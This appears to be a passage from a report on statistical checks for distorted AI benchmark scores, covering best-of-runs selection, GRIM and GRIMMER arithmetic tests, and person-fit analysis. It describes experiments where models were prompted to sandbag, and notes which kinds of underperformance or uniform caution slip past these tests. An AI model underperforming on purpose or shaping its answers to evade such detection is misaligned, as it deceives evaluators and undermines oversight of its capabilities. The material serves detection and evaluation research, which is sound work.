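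Francis accepts the arithmetic but says nobody can tell from the published studies whether the bias is that small. The same 100 successes could have come with five hidden failures and a slightly weaker effect, or with 103 hidden failures and an effect half as strong. Psychologists often leave this question unresolved, but evaluators could measure the exaggeration in a benchmark result with fresh runs.

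Simonsohn also objected that Francis had published almost only the analyses that found too many successes. Simonsohn (2013), in *It really just does not follow*, concludes that developers of new statistical tests should anticipate misuse and build in safeguards. Francis admits to the selection but argues that it does not change the result for any one article. The selection does leave each calculation unchanged, but a critic who checks 50 model announcements and reports the most suspicious should also say how many passed.

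### The best of several runs

Publishing the highest of several scores raises the result and narrows the spread, because a low score is published only if every run goes badly. With ten runs, the chance that even the best score is below the model's true average is 1 in 1,024, so published scores rarely fall below that average.

The table shows the effect when scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs to choose from | Average rise in the published score, in standard deviations | Share of the original variance that remains |
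|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 56% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 28% |

With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best of ten runs is 2.5 points too high on average. A left-tail test on ten published scores, each the best of ten runs, would detect their reduced spread about 60% of the time. But developers rarely publish ten scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

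Publishing only the best of several runs can make one of two equally good models appear to win every benchmark. Suppose two such models are compared on eight benchmarks, and on each one a developer publishes the best of ten runs of its own model beside a single run of the rival's. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the developer's model wins a given benchmark ten times out of 11, ignoring ties. It wins all eight 47% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the developer had run it only once on each.

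A tester who knew that the models were equal would find eight wins very suspicious. If the tester instead assumed that the true lead was the average reported lead of 2.5 points, each win would seem to have an 86% chance and all eight together a 30% chance, so the test would not flag the results.

Fresh runs are a better check. If a score was the best of ten runs, it should fall by about 2.5 points when an independent tester averages ten new ones. A fall of that size on one benchmark is weak evidence because it is only 1.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance, but the same average fall over eight benchmarks is about four standard deviations.

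### Selection in machine-learning research

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion and related problems. In a random sample of articles, they found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results. In a separate search, they found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with a standard numerical method, and 76 of them claimed that the machine-learning method was faster.

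These counts do not prove selection. If the new methods were faster, most honest comparisons would favour them, and nobody knows the power of each project. McGreivy and Hakim found better evidence of selection in articles on physics-informed neural networks, a type of model known to be slower than standard methods at these problems. Only 5 of 60 such articles mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 put the speed comparison in the abstract. Researchers seem to report speed when it makes their method look good.

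Many of the wins also came against weak opponents. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 articles compared their method with a needlessly slow standard method, or did not compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, that method beat machine learning in seven. An AI developer could similarly weaken a rival's model by testing it with a bad prompt or a low reasoning setting. Each win would then be likely, so a test based on the reported leads would not find more wins than expected.

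The review covers one area of research, and McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings on selective reporting as evidence and not proof.

Choosing among seeds is harder to observe, but it can be simulated. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, study training methods that add random noise so that a model reveals little about individual people in its data. They trained an image classifier 500 times at each of five settings, changing only the seed between runs at the same setting. Four settings used different amounts of privacy noise, and one used none. They then drew ten of the 500 results and presented the best three as a "new method", with three drawn at random from the same 500 as the old one. Any apparent improvement was false because the two methods were identical.

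They repeated this 1,000 times at each setting. By a common rule of thumb, the new method is better if its average minus its standard deviation is higher than the old method's average plus its standard deviation. The fake method passed in 345 to 402 of 1,000 trials. It passed a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, in 141 to 191. Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 passes with honestly chosen seeds. The false wins were least common without privacy noise and most common with the most noise.

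The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.23 percentage points, so choosing the best three of ten would add only about a quarter of a point on average. The rule of thumb fails so often partly because choosing the best results shrinks the error bars as well as raising the average. The highest and lowest of the best three are on average 0.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.7 for three random results.

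### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own model seemed to be getting too few votes.

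If all 27 versions had been equally good, the winner's measured rating would be about two standard errors too high on average. Developers have legitimate reasons to test several versions, and the highest-rated one may really be the best. Only the part of its advantage that comes from luck in the votes is an error.

The site's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model that the developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast new votes. The operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after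 release. They also said they would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

How quickly new votes reduce the error depends on how the rating treats the old ones. Suppose a version wins after 2,000 private votes, and the rating counts all votes equally. Half of the original error remains after 2,000 new votes, and a tenth remains after 18,000. If the rating used only votes cast after release, the error would disappear at once.

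Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per developer. Publishing every score would show outsiders how many attempts each developer made, which they need to estimate how much of a developer's rating to attribute to luck. Neither a left-tail test nor an excess-significance test can recover the number of attempts from one published rating per developer.

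### Counting scores on either side of a threshold

The caliper test checks for selection without estimating statistical power. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* (2025) describes it as counting the results in two narrow intervals of equal width, one just above the threshold for significance and one just below it. Without selection, the number of results should not jump at a z-score of 1.96, so the two counts should be about equal. If 14 results are just above the threshold and four just below, the chance of a split at least that uneven in the suspected direction would be about 1.5% without selection.

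The test still works when the studies cover completely different effects, but it leaves out most of the data. Suppose the z-scores are spread evenly over a range of five standard errors. An interval of 5% on each side of 1.96 would then contain about 4% of them, which is 40 results out of 1,000 but only four out of 100. Even if all four were on the suspicious side, the p-value would be 6%.

Schneck (2017), in *Examining publication bias*, compared the caliper test with three others in simulations and found that it had reasonable power only with 1,000 studies. Intervals of 15% or 20% contain more results but caused too many false alarms, because unbiased results may not be spread evenly over such a wide range. The excess-significance test did better when all the studies had the same true effect. Schneck recommends the 5% caliper test for large collections of studies on different questions.

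A version of the test for AI safety thresholds would look for too many scores just below the threshold. If steering put three-quarters of the nearby scores below it, the test would detect this about 90% of the time with 30 nearby scores. If steering put two-thirds of them there, the test would need around 55 nearby scores to detect it 80% of the time. If only 4% of scores are close enough to count, getting 30 nearby scores would require about 750 scores in total. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two scores near its virology threshold of 0.80, both above it.

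The tester would have to combine many evaluations, each with a threshold that the developer had set before testing. Measuring each score's distance from its threshold in standard errors would put long and short tests on the same scale. Short tests would still be harder to use, since a 20-question test with a threshold of 80% has no possible scores between 75% and 80%. Ten runs of one model should count as one result, because they all reflect the same ability.

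The data would also have to include models that developers tested but never released. If developers hold back models that cross a threshold, as a safety policy may require, the released models will mostly score below it even if nobody manipulates a score. A regulator could collect such data by requiring every developer to report all its results, including those from versions of a model saved during training.

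## Arithmetic checks on reported scores

A caliper test may need hundreds of scores, but arithmetic can sometimes show that a single score is wrong. The mean of a given number of whole numbers can take only certain values. If ten people each answer yes or no, the share who answer yes can be 10% or 20% but never 17%. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks reported means for impossible values like this.

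Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published the test in 2017 and applied it to psychology articles. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 36 of the 71 articles with enough detail to check appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

To apply GRIM, the tester finds the range of exact values that would round to the reported mean, multiplies both ends by the number of people, and looks for a whole number in between. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes ten patients with a reported average of 56.47 on a symptom checklist. Their scores must add up to between 564.65 and 564.75. That range contains no whole number, so the average is impossible if the checklist gives whole-number scores.

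### Possible and impossible benchmark scores

GRIM works on percentages as well as means, according to *GRIM*, a guide to the scrutiny software package, which runs the test. It therefore applies to any benchmark that marks each question right or wrong.

A model that gets 146 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right scores 73.7%, and one that gets 147 right scores 74.2%, so no single run can score 74.0%. Only 199 totals are possible, from 0 to 198, but there are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0, so about 80% of those percentages are impossible. Someone who made up ten GPQA Diamond scores without knowing this would have about a one in ten million chance of picking ten possible ones.

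Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single-run score with one decimal place must end in an even digit. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's worst run scored 28.8% (144 tasks) and its best scored 32.4% (162 tasks).

The check becomes weaker with more questions or more averaged runs. An average over several runs is the fraction of all attempts that were correct, so more attempts allow more possible scores. The table shows the effect for GPQA Diamond.

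| Runs averaged | Questions times runs | Share of one-decimal scores that are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 80% |
| 2 | 396 | 60% |
| 3 | 594 | 41% |
| 4 | 792 | 21% |
| 5 | 990 | 1% |
| 6 or more | 1,188 or more | None |

Once the number of questions times the number of runs reaches 1,000, every score with one decimal place is possible. With two decimal places, the threshold is 10,000. Eight runs, the usual minimum for GPQA Diamond, give 1,584 attempts. GRIM therefore can't detect an error in their average if it is reported to one decimal place, but if it is reported to two, 84% of values are impossible.

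### Finding the number of runs

An average of several runs can be a score that no single run could produce. For example, a single run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions cannot score 74.0%. Two runs can average 74.0%, with 293 right answers out of 396, but three runs cannot, because 439 out of 594 is 73.9% and 440 is 74.1%. If the developer used all 198 questions and marked each one right or wrong, a reported 74.0% must be an average of two runs, or of four or more.

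A table of scores gives stronger evidence than a single score. The average of two runs matches a possible single-run score only if the combined number of right answers is even, which happens about half the time. If a developer averages two runs for each of ten models without saying so, the chance that all ten averages are possible single-run scores is about one in 1,000.

GRIM can prevent a false alarm in a left-tail test. Suppose ten published scores appear to be single runs of one model, but each is the average of four runs. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, so a test that uses the single-run baseline would flag these genuine scores about 85% of the time. GRIM would almost certainly reveal the mistake first, because only about a quarter of four-run averages are possible scores for a single run, and the chance that all ten would pass is about one in a million.

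GRIM can also suggest that scores reported as averages came from single runs. Suppose a developer says that each of its ten GPQA Diamond scores is an average of eight runs. About a fifth of such averages would match a score that a single run could produce, so the chance that all ten would is about one in ten million. If all ten do match, the developer probably published single runs, perhaps the best of each eight. Choosing the best runs is a form of steering, but GRIM could detect it here only because the developer misdescribed the scores.

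### Impossible standard deviations

GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya introduced in 2016, extends the GRIM test from means to standard deviations. The tester finds the whole-number totals that fit the reported mean, then checks whether any set of whole numbers with one of those totals has the reported standard deviation.

For example, a developer might report that three runs of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, averaged 75.8%. The only total that fits is 450 correct answers out of 594, an average of 150 per run. If the runs had 149, 150 and 151 correct answers, the sample standard deviation is one question, or 0.5 points. The next smallest possibility is 149, 149 and 152, which gives 0.9 points. A reported sample standard deviation of 0.7 points therefore seems impossible.

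A reported standard deviation that doesn't match these figures may still be correct. The figures come from dividing the sum of the squared distances from the mean by one less than the number of runs, but some software divides by the number of runs, which gives the two sets of scores standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 points. A reported value of 0.2 would be impossible with either formula. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* warns that GRIMMER is more sensitive than GRIM to the choice of formula and to rounding.

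GRIMMER can detect a small standard deviation invented to make a benchmark look reliable by showing that no set of runs could have produced it. A left-tail test instead gives the probability of such close agreement between runs.

Many evaluation reports also give a standard error for a single run. Under the naive binomial formula, it depends only on the score and the number of questions. A score of 76.8% on 198 questions gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so a reported 1.5 would mean that the tester used another formula, more questions or several runs.

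### Scores that contradict each other

Some evaluations measure how well a system sorts cases into two classes, such as dangerous and harmless messages. The results fit into a confusion matrix, a table of four counts showing the right and wrong answers for each class. Testers usually publish summary scores instead of the counts. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (here, the dangerous messages) that the system identifies correctly, specificity is the same share for negative cases, and accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right.

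These scores all come from the same four counts, so they can contradict each other even if each is possible on its own. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) is free software that looks for such contradictions. The user enters the number of positive and negative cases, which leaves two unknown counts, the positives and the negatives that the system got right. For every possible number of correct positives, the software works out how many correct negatives would give each reported score, allowing for rounding, and checks whether one whole number fits all the scores. If no number of correct positives passes this check, no confusion matrix with those totals could have produced the scores.

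In Kovács and Fazekas's example, a system correctly identifies 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative ones, which gives an accuracy of 84.64%, a sensitivity of 81%, and an F1 score of 0.4894. These figures pass the consistency check, but they fail if the accuracy is changed to 84.74%. GRIM alone would also reject 84.74%, because no whole number out of 1,100 gives that percentage. It would accept 84.73%, though, which is 932 out of 1,100. With 81 correct positives, that accuracy requires 851 correct negatives and an F1 score of 0.491, which contradicts the reported 0.4894.

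A simpler check needs no software. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, because it is their average weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases. Readers can also estimate the share of positive cases from the three scores.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a paper on predicting premature births that reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. The accuracy is about 48% of the way from the specificity to the sensitivity, so about 48% of the test cases must have been premature births. In the original data, only 38 of 300 cases, or about 13%, were premature births.

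The researchers had added artificial examples of premature births, created from the real ones, to bring the number to 244. That is acceptable in training, but if near-copies of the training examples also appear in the test, the scores will be far too high. The paper did not specify whether the test included artificial examples. It used five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into five parts, test on each part after training on the other four, and average the results. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 possible ways of distributing the original cases among the five parts and found that none could produce the reported scores, but that the scores were possible with 244 examples of premature births.

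An earlier team rebuilt the methods of 11 papers on the subject and concluded that this mistake was the most likely reason for the papers' nearly perfect results. The arithmetic supports the same conclusion with much less work. AI developers could use it to look for undisclosed changes to a test set if the evaluation report gives at least three related scores.

### What audits have found

Shepperd and colleagues audited 49 papers on software defect prediction, which uses machine learning to find the parts of a program most likely to contain bugs. They found demonstrable errors in 22 of them. In 16 papers, the reported results were inconsistent with any valid confusion matrix or with other information in the paper. Seven papers reported many significance tests without adjusting for the number of tests. One paper had both problems and is included in both counts.

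The 49 papers contained 2,456 results, of which 262 (11%) were inconsistent. Another 715 (29%) had too little information to check. An inconsistency could come from something as minor as a copying error. Kovács and Fazekas warn that the tool Shepperd and colleagues used can flag correct results as inconsistent because it does not account for the effects of averaging, so some of the 262 results may be sound.

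The other main audit covers software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2021) examines 100 papers that all used the same 20 test images. Each image shows a bright disc surrounded by black, which fills about 31% of the image. Some researchers scored only the disc, while others also counted the black pixels, which are easy to classify correctly. Counting them raises a human expert's accuracy from 94.7% to 96.4%, a much larger difference than the 0.1-point improvements that many papers claimed.

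The reported scores of 36 papers fitted the first method and those of 28 fitted the second. The remaining 36 fitted neither, so those researchers must have evaluated their software in some other way or reported wrong numbers. Fazekas and Kovács later described about 30% of the scores as inconsistent. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 30%, out of 100 highly cited papers, but the original count is 36. Two papers reported an average accuracy higher than both their sensitivity and their specificity.

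Of the 29 papers that said which area they had scored, only 15 reported scores consistent with that description. In 91 of the 100 papers, the ranking of methods included scores that were not comparable. After Kovács and Fazekas converted the scores to a common basis and removed the 36 that fitted neither method, the top-ranked paper was the one originally ranked 30th.

Of the papers that gave scores for individual images, 20 failed the test. Fifteen of those would have passed if they had published only the averages over all the images. The true number of inconsistent papers may therefore be higher than 36. Benchmark results would be much easier to check if papers published them for each run and each subject instead of as one overall average.

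The 2026 audit by Destefanis and colleagues examined a random sample of 101 software defect prediction papers from 2019 to 2023. It found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. These were problems of experimental design and reporting, such as failing to test a method on unseen data, so the total does not show how often the scores were impossible. Almost half the papers gave too little information to be reproduced easily.

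### Detecting tables that AI made up

A language model can write a whole research paper, including tables of results from experiments that nobody ran. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) presents a method for detecting such tables from unusual patterns instead of impossible values.

Convincing numbers are harder to invent than headings and row labels, which are easy to imitate because thousands of real papers use similar ones. TAB-AUDIT uses a language model to measure separately how predictable a table's digits and text are. In fabricated tables, the text tends to be conventional while the digits are unusual by comparison. The method also looks for numbers that are too tidy. Fabricated tables had more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell steadily, and fewer decimal places.

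Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on these features, using language-processing papers, some written by human researchers and others fabricated by GPT-4o. On papers it had not seen, the classifier scored a fabricated paper as more suspicious than a human one 98.7% of the time. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of the human papers, it caught 93% of the fabricated ones.

For papers by the newer GPT-5.2, the first measure fell to 88.3%, and the classifier caught only 22% of the fabricated papers at a similar false-alarm rate. Tables from more recent models may be even harder to detect. People also find the task difficult; three doctoral students who judged 50 tables scored 66% on the first measure, only moderately better than guessing. Huang and colleagues recommend using TAB-AUDIT to choose which papers to examine by hand, and say its results are not evidence of misconduct.

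### Honest scores that fail

Fazekas and Kovács point out that their checks involve no probability, so a failure proves that either the reported scores or the tester's assumptions about how the developer calculated them are wrong. Honest benchmark scores can also fail.

The developer may have dropped some questions, for example because they were faulty or because the model's answers were cut off. A score of 74.0% on GPQA Diamond is possible with two questions removed (145 right out of 196) or with six removed (142 out of 192). Readers may not be able to tell from published scores alone whether a developer dropped questions or averaged several runs.

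Partial credit allows scores between those possible under pass/fail grading. In the desktop experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% on 50 tasks. A tester who assumed pass/fail grading would call this score impossible, since every score would then be a multiple of 2%.

Weighting has a similar effect. Suppose a benchmark has 120 chemistry questions and 80 physics questions, and a model gets 90 and 50 of them right. It has answered 70% of the questions correctly, but the average of its two subject scores, 75% and 62.5%, is 68.75%. No whole number of right answers out of 200 gives that percentage. Fazekas and Kovács found that two of seven influential papers on classifying skin lesions had scores that seriously contradicted their descriptions. An unusual weighted average explained the contradiction in one of them.

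Combining several measurements can also lead a critic to divide by the wrong number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recounts a dispute over experiments in which men rated smells. A critic judged averages impossible by assuming that each man gave one whole-number rating per smell. The researchers replied that they had combined two or three ratings, so the right number to divide by was two or three times the number of men, which made some of the averages possible.

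Rounding can also affect whether a score passes GRIM. A model that answers 152 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly scores 76.77%, which rounds to 76.8%. Software that truncates instead of rounding would report 76.7%, which fails GRIM. Dropping a trailing zero also matters, because 74% is a possible rounded score on this benchmark but 74.0% is not.

Data can be unreliable even when an impossible average has an innocent explanation. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 had reported average self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77, which correctly rounded averages of whole-number scores could not produce. Totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so dropping the last digit instead of rounding would explain both averages. But the journal later retracted the article over concerns about its data and p-values.

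### Steered scores that pass

These checks can find calculation errors, misdescribed methods and carelessly invented numbers, but not steering in a score from a real run that the developer describes accurately. However a model chooses its mistakes, it gets a whole number of questions right, so its score is arithmetically possible. For example, a model that keeps a running count and stops at 250 correct answers out of 500 scores 50.0%, which passes. A developer's best run out of ten would pass too.

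When Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to underperform on 250 questions, all nine scores were multiples of 0.4% and would pass GRIM. An invented score can pass just as easily if someone chooses the number of right answers first and then calculates the percentage. If a developer fabricated the answer logs or training records behind a score, the score calculated from them would pass automatically.

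## Patterns in individual answers when the total looks normal

Even if a steered score passes the arithmetic checks and varies normally between runs, the pattern of individual answers may still look suspicious. A model that holds its score down has to fail questions it could have answered, and unless it picks them carefully, they won't be the ones a weaker model would fail.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

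Two models that each score 70% on a 100-question test may fail the same 30 questions or have no failures in common. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 questions. Pairs of models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions to which the two models gave different wrong answers. The testers had fixed the prompts and turned off random sampling, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

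Newer models also differ in their mistakes. On *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors on 483 passages. They shared 27 of those errors, and each made eight that the other did not.

Every run produces this information, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes testers for routinely discarding it after calculating the totals. To show that sharing is practical, the paper presents an archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Large gaps remain in the available data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, had to use average scores because question-level results were unavailable for many of them.

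### A formula for each question

Educational testers analyse individual answers with item response theory, in which an item is a question. The two-parameter version of the theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination, a, controls how quickly that chance changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. A question therefore separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones more sharply as its discrimination rises, and provides almost no information about ability when its discrimination is near zero.

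Software estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination by finding the values that best fit a table of which models got which questions right.

If the formula gives 70%, about 70% of models with that ability should get the question right, but any one of them may get it right on every run or wrong on every run. The formula's result therefore differs from the success chance used to calculate the baseline variance, and it can help a tester judge a single run, even at temperature zero.

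### Person-fit in a five-question test

A person-fit statistic measures how well one test-taker's answers match the pattern that the formula predicts. The most common one, l_z, dates from 1985. The tester estimates the model's ability, calculates its chance P on each question, and adds up the logarithm of P for each right answer and of 1 − P for each wrong one. This sum is the log-likelihood, and

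l_z = (log-likelihood − its expected value) / its standard deviation

Suppose two models take a five-question test and both get three questions right. If the questions have equal discrimination, any three right answers give the same ability estimate, so the formula predicts that both models have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

| Question | Predicted chance | Model A | Model B |
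|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 80% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 70% | Right | Right |
| 4 | 40% | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 20% | Wrong | Right |
| Score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of this pattern | | 24% | 0.11% |
| Log-likelihood | −2.61 | −1.42 | −6.79 |
| l_z | 0 | 1.07 | −3.76 |

The log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 1.11. Model A failed the two hardest questions, so its answers fit slightly better than average. Model B failed the two easiest and passed the two hardest, which puts its log-likelihood 3.76 standard deviations below the expected value.

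Adding up the probabilities of the possible patterns shows that a value that low would occur about once in 430 attempts. A bell curve gives about once in 12,000, but it is a poor approximation with only five questions. Calculating or simulating the distribution is safer on short tests.

Person-fit statistics could expose some of the steering methods that leave the total looking normal. Suppose a 100-question test has 20 questions of each of these five types, and a model that could answer all of them lowers its score to 60% by failing questions without regard to difficulty. Its l_z would average about −6.7, whether it makes random errors, fails a fixed set chosen at random, or keeps a running count. One run would be enough, while the tests on total scores need several.

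Answers can also fit too well. A model that passed exactly the 60 easiest questions and failed the 40 hardest would have an l_z of 4.8, because honest test-takers get some hard questions right by luck and some easy ones wrong through carelessness. But unusual regularity can also have innocent causes. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model filled in a questionnaire while playing various people. Repeated answers from the same imaginary person varied only about a third as much as a formula fitted to human answers implied, even though the model had no target to hit.

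Person-fit statistics are less sensitive than they look because the tester estimates ability from the same answers being checked, so the estimate partly adjusts to any misfit. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains that l_z therefore varies less than a standard bell curve, even on long tests, and the usual cutoffs flag too few people. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation corrects this. In the five-question example, the standard deviation falls from 1.11 to 1.07, which changes Model B's l_z from −3.76 to −3.90.

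The other problem is that testers usually estimate the difficulty of the questions from a reference group that includes the unusual responders they hope to find, as Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*. If several models in the reference group deliberately failed the same virology questions, those questions would just look hard, and another model that failed them would look normal. Braeken and van Laar propose fitting two groups at once, one that answers normally and one that answers in a specified unusual way, and calculating the odds that each test-taker belongs to the unusual group. This requires the tester to specify in advance what unusual answers look like.

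### Models told to look safer

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero. A "right" answer was the safe one, which could mean refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that looked harmful, or telling the truth. Ability here means a tendency to give safe answers.

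Studies of human tests often have thousands of test-takers, and 192 models is a small sample for estimating two numbers per question. A question that happens to divide a small group neatly will look more informative than it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by splitting the models in half. The 25 questions from the AdvBench benchmark that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised this to 68%.

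They also found that the eight benchmarks measure more than one ability. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the differences between models. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If a tester combined both kinds of question into one safety scale, an honest but strict model would seem to pass hard questions and fail easy ones. Person-fit analysis therefore makes more sense within one benchmark.

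For the sandbagging experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. In a system prompt, they told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This was meant to make the model look safer than it normally is, so sandbagging raised the score in this experiment. In the uniform version, the instruction applied to every request. In the targeted version, it applied only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and in the triggered version, it applied only to requests containing a certain phrase. Each version came in three wordings: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive.

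To set the cutoff, they calculated l_z for 171 models without the special prompt and chose −0.87, the value below which the lowest tenth fell. This sets the false-alarm rate at 10%. On a standard bell curve, the lowest tenth lies below −1.28, so using that textbook cutoff would have flagged fewer honest models but might also have missed more sandbagging.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs that person-fit flagged | Change in estimated ability |
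|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category (targeted) | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| When a phrase appeared (triggered) | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| On every request (uniform) | 11 of 31 (35%) | Median of +1.69 |

Selective caution is easy to detect because the model refuses requests that similar models usually accept and accepts others that they usually refuse. Uniform caution makes the model resemble one that is naturally stricter, so its pattern of answers does not look odd. Person-fit flagged seven of ten uniform runs with the incentive wording, but only four of 21 with the other two wordings.

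The ability-shift test can detect sandbagging that person-fit misses. The tester estimates the model's ability from 40 questions and compares it with an earlier estimate. The test flags a run if the difference exceeds the smallest one that 40 questions can reliably detect between two models of that ability. The median shift under uniform sandbagging was 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusing from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. The test flagged 84% of uniform runs, including all the plain and persona runs that person-fit had missed. Flagging runs that failed either test detected 94% to 97% of sandbagging in all three versions.

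Each of these rates comes from only about 30 runs, so they are imprecise. If the runs were independent, 29 detections out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%. Flagging every run that fails either test will also tend to raise the false-alarm rate above 10%. The ability-shift test needs an honest earlier result for comparison, which wouldn't exist for a model that had sandbagged since its first evaluation.

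The sandbagging was also naive, because the models were prompted to sandbag but not to keep their answers statistically plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch, and that their experiments do not show that the tests would work against a model trained to evade them. They also did not test the case that worries most people, a model that hides a dangerous capability. The same calculations would apply with the direction reversed, but the detection rates could be very different.

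They also tested whether they could identify a model from its answers, a method they call a response fingerprint. They asked each of 16 models offered online 500 questions and matched the new answers to earlier ones. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names.

A fingerprint needs its own baseline, because a model doesn't give exactly the same answers every time. The typical model's results differed between runs on 2.8% of questions on one benchmark, and on 25% on another, where small changes in wording could change whether an answer was marked correct. One model's answers differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, when the expected figure for that model was 2%, so something about the service had changed even though it had the same name.

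If a developer published the answer it reported for each question, an independent tester could run the released model and check whether it was likely to have produced those answers. This could help detect practices like the one LeCun described at Meta, where the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks.

### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists have long had to decide whether a patient who claims memory loss is pretending. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. Out of 100 questions, the chance of getting 35 or fewer right is about 0.2%, so someone who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

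*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, forced choice tests catch 40% to 60% of people who fake and clear about 95% of those who don't. Nearly half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

Orthey and colleagues tried to catch this more careful group. They asked students to pretend to be red-green colour-blind and pick the green square in each of 100 pairs, then analysed the 73 who said they had mixed their answers. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time, instead of 50%. Ranking people by their number of switches placed a faker above a simulated colour-blind person 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model that scored 50% by strictly alternating right and wrong answers would be far easier to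 catch, because it would switch 499 times in 500 questions instead of about 250.

For some students, the researchers also made the squares fainter or more vivid. Vividness makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but 28% of the fakers showed a significant relationship between vividness and accuracy, compared with 5% of the simulated colour-blind people. Some fakers did better on vivid squares and others did worse, apparently because they had different ideas of how colour-blindness works. Orthey and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which fakers scored below chance on easy questions and close to chance on hard ones. Honest test-takers do better on easy questions, so answers like these would have very low person-fit.

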